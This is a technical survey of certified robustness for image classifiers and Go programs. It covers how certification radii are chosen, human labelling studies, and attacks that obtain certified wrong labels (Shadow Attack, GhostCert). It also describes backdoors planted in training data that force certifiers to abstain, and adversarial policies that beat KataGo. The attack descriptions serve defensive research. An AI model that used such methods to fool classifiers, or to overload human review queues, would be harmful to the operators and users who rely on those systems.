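A network can ignore meaningful strokes and still score well on MNIST because the dataset contains hardly any images on which this would cause errors. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified dataset in which each input has a true feature and a spurious one. The true feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is +1 or −1, and in the curated data it nearly always has the same sign as the true one. A classifier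 that uses only the spurious feature is accurate on this data and withstands any change of up to 0.99. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's output.

Training on rotated and shifted digits weakens these accidental regularities. It made the robust models agree with people more often, but the ones trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

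### Why no single radius avoids both errors

A distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The l-infinity distance on MNIST does not meet this condition. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels changes some pixels from black to white, so the shifted image is at a distance close to 1.0 from the original, although the digit is the same. Tramèr and colleagues needed a distance of only 0.4 to turn many digits into different ones.

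Let ε*(x) be the distance from a digit x to the nearest image with a different true label, and consider a digit whose shifted copy lies farther away than that. A certificate with a radius below ε*(x) doesn't cover the shifted copy, so the model may misread it. A radius above ε*(x) covers an image whose true label has changed, and the model must misread that image because the certificate guarantees the same output throughout the radius. A radius large enough to cover the shifted copy would include almost every possible image.

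Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change of l2 size 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A classifier certified at a radius of 19 around the original picture would have to label the altered picture a goldfinch.

It is safer to choose a radius that is too small than one that is too large. An excessive radius guarantees a mistake, but other defences can catch mistakes that a small radius does not rule out. A small radius may still do harm, since Tramèr and colleagues found that even training for radii below 0.1 made models worse than an undefended network at recognising digits that had changed by 0.3 or 0.4.

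By their Lemma 4, constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people, so we can't simply look for a better distance. If we had an aligned distance, we could keep one labelled image of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest one. By the definition of alignment, that label would always be right. Conversely, if we had a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 between images it gives the same label and 1 between all others.

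*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that pixel distance is far from this ideal. A classifier that gave each MNIST digit the label of its nearest training image was right only about 21% of the time.

The lemma shows that any formula that separates meaningful changes from meaningless ones must already solve the classification problem. An operator doesn't need such a formula, because the premise about the radius holds if the radius is below ε*(x) for every image that receives a certificate. But a trustworthy lower bound on ε*(x) is hard to find.

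### Distances between classes

One way to justify a radius is to measure how far apart the classes in a dataset are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. They prove that, for any such dataset, some classifier labels every image correctly and keeps that label within a distance r. Their proof uses a classifier that chooses the nearest class, which works because an image changed by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from all others.

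By this measure, a radius of 0.4 is acceptable for MNIST, because the smallest l-infinity distance between a test digit and a training digit with a different label is 0.812, and half of that is 0.406. A radius of 0.3 is acceptable even when we compare training digits with each other, where the smallest distance is 0.737. But people changed their answer for 88% of the handmade images at 0.4 and 26% at 0.3.

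The measure fails because it covers only collected images, while an attacker can draw new ones. The distance to the nearest collected image of another class is an upper limit on ε*(x), but justifying a radius requires a lower limit. The measured distance also tends to shrink as the dataset grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.88 among 10,000 MNIST digits, while Yang and colleagues found 0.737 in the larger training set.

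Class distances can therefore show that a radius is too large, but not that it is small enough. The 2020 comparison found two different signs only 0.07 apart, or about 18 brightness levels, in a set of traffic-sign pictures, so a larger radius would be wrong for at least those pictures. Class distances are also a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) got the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training with less than a fifth of the radius the class distances suggested.

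### Experiments with people

A more direct method is to ask people to label the altered pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 classifier with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and researchers generally assume that changes this small preserve the true label. The attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled these altered pictures and were correct about 64% of the time. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy under this attack is about 90%.

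Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the pictures. A picture counted as valid if one person gave the original label with high confidence, or if at least two of the four labellers gave it. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same new label as the classifier, but the standard test still counts these as classifier errors.

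ε*(x) is therefore at most 8/255 for about 280 pictures, nearly 3% of the test set. Labels from three members of the research team are weak evidence for an exact figure. However, the attack was designed to fool a classifier rather than people, so a search for changes that mislead people might find more such pictures.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect with another robust classifier. At 8/255, a lecture audience took an altered picture of a house for a road and an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. The test was informal, with only two pictures and a short list of possible answers.

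Other studies measure whether people can see the change at all. A change that nobody can see does not alter what people recognise, so the visibility threshold can serve as a cautious lower limit for ε*(x). In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face pictures and said which one contained noise, or that the two were the same. At 8/255 they were right 61% of the time, which the study interprets as close to the threshold. For scans of marks on paper ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found changes imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255.

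The threshold depends on the images, and researchers don't always adjust for this. *SORA* (2026) lowers the limit to 3/255 for grey images of tissue, to avoid changing their true labels, but keeps 8/255 for its other datasets because earlier work used it. *RAID* (2025) points out that an l-infinity limit does not measure how distorted an image looks, and avoids calling its own changes imperceptible even at 8/255. The noise in these studies was also meant to fool models, and noise of the same size meant to mislead people could be easier to see.

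The best test for an operator is therefore to have people label pictures that someone has deliberately altered within the proposed radius. The result depends on how hard the person altering the pictures tries to change the label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled pictures covered by geometric patterns and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. This supports the claim that those patterns preserve the label, but their designers chose them for their effect on models rather than on people. On MNIST, a person with an image editor succeeded in changing the digit people saw more than twice as often as the automated method did under the same limit of 0.4.

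Human labels are expensive, but Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give reason to doubt that a robust model could do the labelling instead. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers choose different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures made using it, each classifier matched an individual participant's answer 49 to 51% of the time, while the other participants' majority answer matched it 85 to 87% of the time.

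The average of about 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers matches each answer. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's answers 67% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81% of the time. Robust models are therefore better than chance at predicting human labels but not accurate enough to replace human labellers.

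### A separate radius for each input

Since ε*(x) differs between images, a single radius for a whole dataset is either too large for some images or unnecessarily small for others. For example, turning a 1 into a 7 takes one extra stroke, while turning a 0 into a 4 takes a much larger change.

Some certification methods already vary the radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, trains a network to choose the noise level that gives each input the largest certified radius. But that radius depends on how stable the classifier's answers are, and they can be stable even where a small change would alter the input's meaning. An operator could use such a method safely only by capping each radius at a separate estimate of ε*(x).

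*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes the safety of a change depend on its direction and the image it starts from, not only its size. A faint new stroke and a slight brightening of the background could then have different size limits. Lemma 4 still applies, since a rule that always separated safe changes from unsafe ones would amount to a perfect classifier.

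### Natural photographs and the conversion between distances

Tramèr and colleagues largely accept that current models' certified radii for natural photographs are usually too small to cause this problem. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had strong robustness at large radii, and they expect the same trade-off on other tasks once models improve.

The reply is convincing for the smoothed ImageNet classifiers with a certified l2 radius of 0.5. Replacing the goldfinch took a change 38 times as large. Within 0.5, an attacker can change 100 colour values by only 0.05 each, which is too little to draw anything recognisable. The reply is less convincing for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Zhang and colleagues certified 33% of the test pictures, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of this size can alter a picture's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues also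 cite a defence that aims for 32/255 on CIFAR-10, a radius at which changes can blend one class into another.

For ImageNet the more serious problem is that the radius leaves out changes that nobody would notice. Cullen and colleagues make this criticism of many current certificates, and their rule for converting between distances shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a certificate covers a radius r in the distance l_p, for inputs with d values. An attacker who measures changes in another distance, l_q, may find adversarial examples of any size above

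min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

To convert from l2 to l-infinity, we set p = 2 and 1/q = 0, so the factor is 1/√d. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.5/388, or about 0.0013. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the l-infinity guarantee covers about a third of a step. Since stored images change only in whole steps, this guarantee doesn't cover any change to them.

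The l2 certificate still protects against some changes to part of the picture, covering a change of one step in up to 16,256 of the values, or about 11% of them. But if an attacker changes every value by one step, the l2 distance is 388/255, or about 1.52, three times the certified radius. Covering 8 steps in every value would take an l2 radius of about 12.2, about four times the radius at which certified accuracy in the 2019 results had fallen to 12%.

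The factor for converting an l-infinity radius to an l2 radius is 1, so the digit network's l-infinity radius of 0.4 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.4. The region it covers extends much further in some directions. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 gives an l2 distance of 0.4 × 28 = 11.2, while the closest differently labelled digits in the 2020 comparison were 3.03 apart. Cullen and colleagues recommend designing certificates for the distance that fits the expected attack, rather than converting them afterwards.

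## Manipulated images that receive certificates

If an attacker alters an image before it reaches a running system, the system has neither the original nor its true label, but it can still compute a certificate for the image it receives. If the alteration is within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the original the same label as the altered image. Attackers who make larger changes can produce images that have both a wrong label and a valid certificate.

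### What follows from a run-time certificate

Let x be the original image, z the image the system receives, and f the classifier. Suppose the system certifies z at radius r and the attacker changed x by at most r.

1. By the certificate, f gives the same label to every image within r of z.
2. The distance from z to x is the same as the distance from x to z, so x is one of those images.
3. Therefore f(x) = f(z), and the attacker has not changed the label.

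Suppose a classifier labels an incoming picture "wolf" with a certificate at radius 0.5. An attacker limited to changes of size 0.5 cannot have changed the label, because the classifier would also have labeled the original "wolf". The label may still be wrong, since the picture may show a husky that the classifier would have mistaken for a wolf without any attack. If the attacker changed the picture by 4, the original is outside the certified radius, so the certificate does not establish what label it would have received.

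The second step also requires a symmetric measure of change. Zargarbashi and colleagues use text as an example. If attackers can insert words, the system has to certify the received text against deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses the three-step argument to defend research on certificates. Its theorem states that an input with a run-time certificate "is not an adversarial example". The wording puts no limit on the attacker, but the proof assumes that the attacker stays within the radius. Under that assumption, the result is valuable because no later attack can overturn it.

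A run-time certificate does not show whether an attacker manipulated the input. An attacker may have altered it within the certified radius, which leaves the prediction unchanged, or beyond the radius, which can change the prediction in any way. Some descriptions claim otherwise, including *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), which states that a run-time certificate can guarantee that no attacker manipulated the input.

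### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence does not by itself show whether anyone has attacked the input. Their example is another constant classifier, which gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image, natural or manipulated, a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.674, or about 0.34.

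The theorem proves only that certified errors are possible, but they are also common in practice. We can count them using measurements by Zargarbashi and colleagues on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with no attacker involved.

| Smoothed classifier (σ = 0.5) | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Wrong labels among the certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy pictures | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
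| Network trained on noisy pictures | 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| Network trained on noisy pictures | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Vision transformer behind a denoiser | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| Vision transformer behind a denoiser | 0.5 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| Vision transformer behind a denoiser | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

A quarter of the labels that the transformer certifies at radius 0.5 are wrong. The share of wrong labels falls as the radius grows, so on ordinary pictures a large radius is some evidence that the label is right. But an attacker who knows that the operator trusts large radii can aim for one. An attacker who instead makes the smallest possible change ends up just across the boundary between two labels, where radii are small. Cullen and colleagues regard trusting large radii under attack as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

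### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to try to produce manipulated images that receive certificates. Earlier attacks looked for a small change that gives a wrong label. Their Shadow Attack instead allows large changes, but keeps them smooth and close to neutral in colour so that the picture still looks natural. It searches for images whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a manipulated picture of a macaw as a bucket, with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original picture.

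On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that the smoothed classifier labelled, the less restricted version of the attack always succeeded, and the more restricted version succeeded 98.5% of the time. The average certified radii were as follows:

| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, manipulated | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | not reported | not reported |
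| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, manipulated images had larger radii on average, as Ghiasi and colleagues say in their summary of the results. On ImageNet, they had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, so the radius still gave some indication of whether an image had been attacked. To save computation, the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, and a full search might have found larger radii.

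### GhostCert

A newer attack, GhostCert, leaves less of that information. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues asked whether much smaller changes could also produce large certificates. GhostCert alters only the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier and follows the outlines of objects. The attacker knows the model, its parameters and the noise level.

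The experiments covered three smoothed defences: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a transformer. For each model and noise level, they used 100 ImageNet pictures that the model had labelled correctly and certified, and allowed changes with an l2 size of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. An untargeted attack succeeded if the model returned any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeded only if the model returned one particular wrong label with a certificate.

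Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded in nearly 100% of untargeted attacks and over 80% of targeted ones, compared with about 40% and just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. More noise made targeted attacks harder. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, untargeted success ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change. With 100 images per setting, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

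In one published example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changed it by 4, and the manipulated version received a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. On the same picture, the Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 to reach a radius of 1.14. Three of the four manipulated images in the published examples have a radius of 1.23, which is the largest that smoothing can return at σ = 0.5 with 1,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.1%. Every noisy copy of those three images therefore probably received the wrong label. Checking the radius could not have distinguished them from the natural pictures that are easiest to classify.

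A change of 4 is ten times a radius of 0.40, but spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture it comes to about 2.6 brightness levels per value. Concentrated on a tenth of the values, it comes to about 8 levels each, which is close to the visibility threshold that other studies found. Vo and colleagues also showed people pairs of manipulated pictures, one from each attack, and people chose GhostCert's as the more natural 58 to 74% of the time. These results support a comparison between the two attacks, but they do not establish that people would fail to notice the changes, since nobody had to tell a manipulated picture from an untouched one.

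The success rates also don't show how many of the manipulated images would meet an operator's minimum radius, because they include wrong labels with certificates of any size. The average radius is reported separately. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 would reject some of these images.

### Why none of these certificates is false

Both groups of attackers state that the certificates remain correct, and a simple argument confirms it. Let S be the certified radius of the original image, which is labeled correctly, and R the certified radius of the manipulated image, which is labeled incorrectly. No image can lie in both certified regions, because it would have two labels, so the distance between the two images must be greater than R + S. In the example, R + S is 1.63 and the attacker moved the image by 4.

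The sum makes attacks harder. If a system accepts only labels with a radius of at least 0.5, an attacker who starts from a correctly labelled picture with a radius of 0.40 has to change it by more than 0.9. Without the run-time check, a change just above 0.40 might be enough. But GhostCert's changes were already several times larger than this minimum, so a modest increase in the required radius would not have stopped them.

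Requiring a much larger certified radius would not work either. To rule out changes of size 4, the system would have to certify received images at a radius of 4. Even at σ = 1.0, smoothing with 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.8, and more noise would lower accuracy further.

Mangal and colleagues would reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, since a model that fails on those has little chance against larger ones. The two experiments do not contradict this, but they show that a certificate should not be taken as a sign that the label is right. Vo and colleagues draw the same conclusion, though they still found DensePure, the strongest of the three defences, to be the most effective certification method.

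### Radii as information for attackers

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an operator who publishes the radius with each label, as a measure of confidence, helps attackers. An attacker need not search within the radius around a correctly labelled image. Once the attacker has found an image with a wrong label, that image's radius shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

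The paper reports that its attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The paper counted only manipulated images that received a certificate. The table compares the attack at σ = 0.5 with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that does not use radii.

| Dataset | Success, with radii | Median change, with radii | Success, standard attack | Median change, standard attack |
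|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 2.02 | 91% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 0.83 | 92% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 1.14 | 82% | 2.05 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rates are almost equal and the changes are 7% and 10% smaller. The larger gain on ImageNet is harder to interpret because the medians cover only successful attacks, and the attack with radii succeeded on fewer pictures, which may have been the easier ones. On ImageNet, the attack with radii took 4.5 seconds per picture instead of 51.

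The effect also occurs in segmentation models, which label each pixel separately. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) computed a radius for each pixel and used the radii to strengthen attacks on these models.

*Et Tu Certifications* proposes releasing only the label and keeping everything else confidential. Hiding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the label's probability. For example, if a service with σ = 0.5 reports a probability of 96%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.75, or about 0.88. The attack still outperformed the others when the attacker had only an estimate of σ.

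Keeping the radii secret is easy and worthwhile, but it is a weak basis for a security claim. An attacker with a copy of the model, as in the GhostCert experiments, can compute the radii without the operator. Others can train a substitute model on the service's answers, which *Et Tu Certifications* accepts as a remaining risk, though one that takes the attacker more effort. A system that answers only when it can certify a radius of at least r reveals that bound with every answer. A claim that depends on secrecy also loses one of the certificate's main advantages, that it holds however much the attacker knows.

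### A missing certificate as a warning

Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. This is sensible if the operator responds by no longer relying on the label. But a missing certificate is a poor indicator of an attack, because unmanipulated images can fail to receive certificates and manipulated images can receive them.

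The first difficulty is false alarms. At a radius of 0.5, the vision transformer in the table of certified errors fails to certify 31.6% of ordinary pictures. Suppose one incoming picture in 1,000 is manipulated, and no manipulated picture receives a certificate. Then 1,000 pictures would produce about 316 false alarms and one real one, so only 0.3% of alarms would indicate an attack. Assuming that no manipulated picture receives a certificate is also generous, since the Shadow Attack and GhostCert are designed to obtain certificates and raise no alarm when they succeed.

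Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that accepts natural images and rejects manipulated ones would be almost as hard to build as a robust classifier. Suppose that a detector accepts every natural image and rejects every wrongly labelled image within a distance ε of one. We can then correctly label an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 by searching all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and using that image's label. The search must succeed, because the original is among the candidates. Every candidate is within ε of the original, so any that the detector accepts has the right label.

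This procedure would take far too long to run, but it shows how much a claim about detection implies. Tramèr applied the same reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. A certificate check avoids this problem only by rejecting many natural images.

### Forced abstention

A system that withholds uncertified labels needs a fallback, and attackers can deliberately trigger it by making the system abstain. The 2019 work on smoothing raised this possibility, and GhostCert's attacks caused abstentions unintentionally. In its targeted attacks on the single network at σ = 0.5, 84% of the attempts with a change of size 2 ended in abstention. At size 10, this fell to 45% because more attempts produced the chosen wrong label.

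Lorenz and colleagues studied attackers who set up the abstentions during training. These attackers plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that they can later add to any input. Here the trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the corner of the picture, and it made certification fail. In one test, the attacker controlled the training of a digit recogniser. About 96% of ordinary digits were still certified at an l-infinity radius of 0.04, but only 10.5% were certified when the square was added.

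Attackers who could only add images to the training data had less consistent results. For the same type of network, the certified share of digits with the trigger fell from 97% to 34% at a radius of 0.02, but only from 95% to 94% at 0.05. Across all their experiments, Lorenz and colleagues report falls of up to 95 percentage points when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Existing backdoor defences, adapted to this attack, had little or no effect. Certifying only ordinary test images before deployment would not have revealed the attack.

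The harm depends on the fallback. If the invented upload filter lets uncertified images through, forcing an abstention is as good as forcing a wrong label. If it blocks them, users lose many harmless pictures even without an attack. If it sends them to human reviewers, the average cost of an image is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where c_model is the cost of running the model with its certificate, c_fallback the cost of a review, and a the share of images on which the model abstains. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model, so the second term soon dominates. The filter accepts 50 images a day from each account. If 100 accounts each submit 50 images that fail certification, and a review takes 30 seconds, the reviewers have almost 42 hours of extra work that day.

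The attacker doesn't need to submit the inputs. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. An attacker could hide the trigger in a software library that many developers use, and the developers' legitimate updates would then fill the reviewers' queue.

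## Images and game positions far from any natural example

GhostCert moved its images several times the certified radius away from the originals, but each one began as a natural photograph. An attacker who can submit any input doesn't need to start from one. An unrestricted adversarial input is one made to fool a model, whether or not it is close to a natural input. It could be a new photograph, a computer rendering or, for a game-playing program, a position no player has reached before. Researchers use the term loosely. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge such images, defines it precisely but, for simplicity, excludes images made without a reference image.

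### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with prizes for both attackers and defenders. The defender's model receives a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker wins by submitting a picture that all the human judges call a bird and the model calls a bicycle, or the reverse. The judges throw out ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, but attackers may otherwise submit any picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models as examples.

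In the contest, a single confident mistake breaks a defence. The model may abstain on every picture an attacker submits, but it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. Attackers get the model's code and parameters, and each team can submit ten pictures a day. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

These rules resemble a security claim because they specify what attackers know, what they can submit, how long they have and what counts as failure. Surviving would have been evidence of security but not proof, because a team could submit at most 900 pictures in 90 days and skilled attackers might not have tried hard enough.

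The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, one that rotates and shifts pictures and two that make small pixel changes. A model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet scored 92.2% on the rotated and shifted pictures, but 1.6% and 4.0% on the other two sets. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three.

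According to the project's web page, Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organisers were then checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest. The page still gave that status in late 2025, so the contest seems never to have started. The warm-up is weak evidence about unrestricted inputs, since Brown and colleagues expected many defences to beat its fixed attacks without resisting others. The later *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) was held to find stronger attacks rather than defences that could survive them.

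### How much of the image space certificates cover

Certificates around test images cannot cover everything an attacker might submit in such a contest. The small colour pictures in CIFAR-10 have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so every possible picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube with volume 1. A certificate with an l2 radius r covers a ball of volume

V = π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1),

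where d is the number of dimensions and Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even. For d = 3,072 and r = 0.5:

1. π^1536 is about 10^763.6.
2. 0.5^3072 is about 10^−924.8.
3. The factorial of 1,536 is about 10^4229.2.
4. The volume is therefore about 10^(763.6 − 924.8 − 4229.2) = 10^−4390.4.

One ball fills at most about 10^−4390 of the cube, and 10,000 balls, one for each test picture, fill at most about 10^−4386. Doubling the radius multiplies a ball's volume by about 10^925, but the ball still fills only about 10^−3466 of the cube.

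These numbers prove little, because nearly all of the cube is coloured noise, which no judge would call a bird and which an attacker has no reason to submit. The pictures that matter also fill only a tiny share of the cube. For example, pictures in which each value is within 0.1 of the value to its left, which makes them smooth from side to side, fill at most 0.2^2976 of it, or about 10^−2080. A set of certificates could therefore cover every recognisable bird and still have almost no volume.

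Recognisable pictures outside the balls are more informative, and they are easy to find. Brightening every value of a test picture of a bird by 3 levels out of 255 moves it an l2 distance of 3/255 × √3072, or about 0.65, which is beyond the radius of 0.5. A person would still see the same bird. An attacker who photographs a different bird will normally produce a picture that is much farther away.

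The operator can instead certify each picture as it arrives, wherever it lies in the cube, but the certificate shows only that the label is stable.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go provides a second example. Its rules settle who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack is valid. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" per move. They estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

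The attacker was another program, which could only place stones or pass, like any player. Wang and colleagues trained it in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the parameters. When KataGo played without search, their first attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this attacker.

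They then trained a second attacker against the modified program. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs.

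More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games at 32 visits, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step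 by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wang and colleagues) | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ban on early passing (Wang and colleagues) | ring | 4,096 | 96% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
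| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The other successful attacks in the table are variations on the ring. People find the differences between these variations slight and can defend against each about equally well, but a program trained on one often fails against another.

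The results after nine rounds show that testing against a single attacker can be misleading. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of its games even when the program used 65,536 visits. The program lost only 4% of its games to the separately trained attacker at 4,096 visits, a sixteenth as many, so someone who tested against only that attacker might have concluded that more search had solved the problem.

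These results show that an attacker can win without altering any input, by steering play into positions that training did not prepare the program for. None of these programs had a certificate, so the results do not refute one, but a certificate that KataGo's move stays the same when someone changes a stone or two would not have prevented this attack. Wang and colleagues compare their attack with concurrent work that made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to a board, which is closer to a small perturbation. They object that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves has easier ways to win.

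The defences increased the computation needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. But finding the attacks is difficult, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A security claim for a Go program could reasonably name a limit on the attacker's computation, but so far that limit would have to be well below the amount used to train the program.

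### Global robustness

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a guarantee that covers every possible input rather than just those near selected inputs. A classifier is globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. It therefore abstains in a band at least ε wide between any two regions with different labels.

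Like *LipNeXt*, their construction uses a Lipschitz bound. Let j be the label with the highest score, y_i the score of label i, and K_i the most that this score can change per unit of distance. The network gets an extra "abstain" score:

y_abstain = max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j) · r].

The abstain score is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the top score's lead could shrink within a distance r. Suppose the bird score is 3.0, the bicycle score is the strongest rival at 1.0, each score can change by at most K = 1 per unit of distance, and r is 0.5. The abstain score is then 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0, so the network answers "bird". If the bird score were 1.8, the network would abstain.

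To get global robustness at distance ε, Leino and colleagues set r to ε/2. Every input that receives a label then has a certified radius of at least ε/2. Since certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, inputs with different labels are more than ε apart.

Computing the abstain score takes almost no extra work once the K values are known. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took about ten hours. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, their network was correct and certified on 58.4% of the pictures. It was correct on 77.0%, counting both certified and uncertified predictions.

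This guarantee isn't limited to a test set and also applies to drawings, renderings and noise. But it only compares inputs with their neighbours. A network might call a picture a bird if it contains enough blue, because the birds in its training pictures were flying. A bicycle photographed against a huge blue sky would then get a high bird score and lie far from the band in which the network abstains, so the network would confidently misclassify it as a bird.

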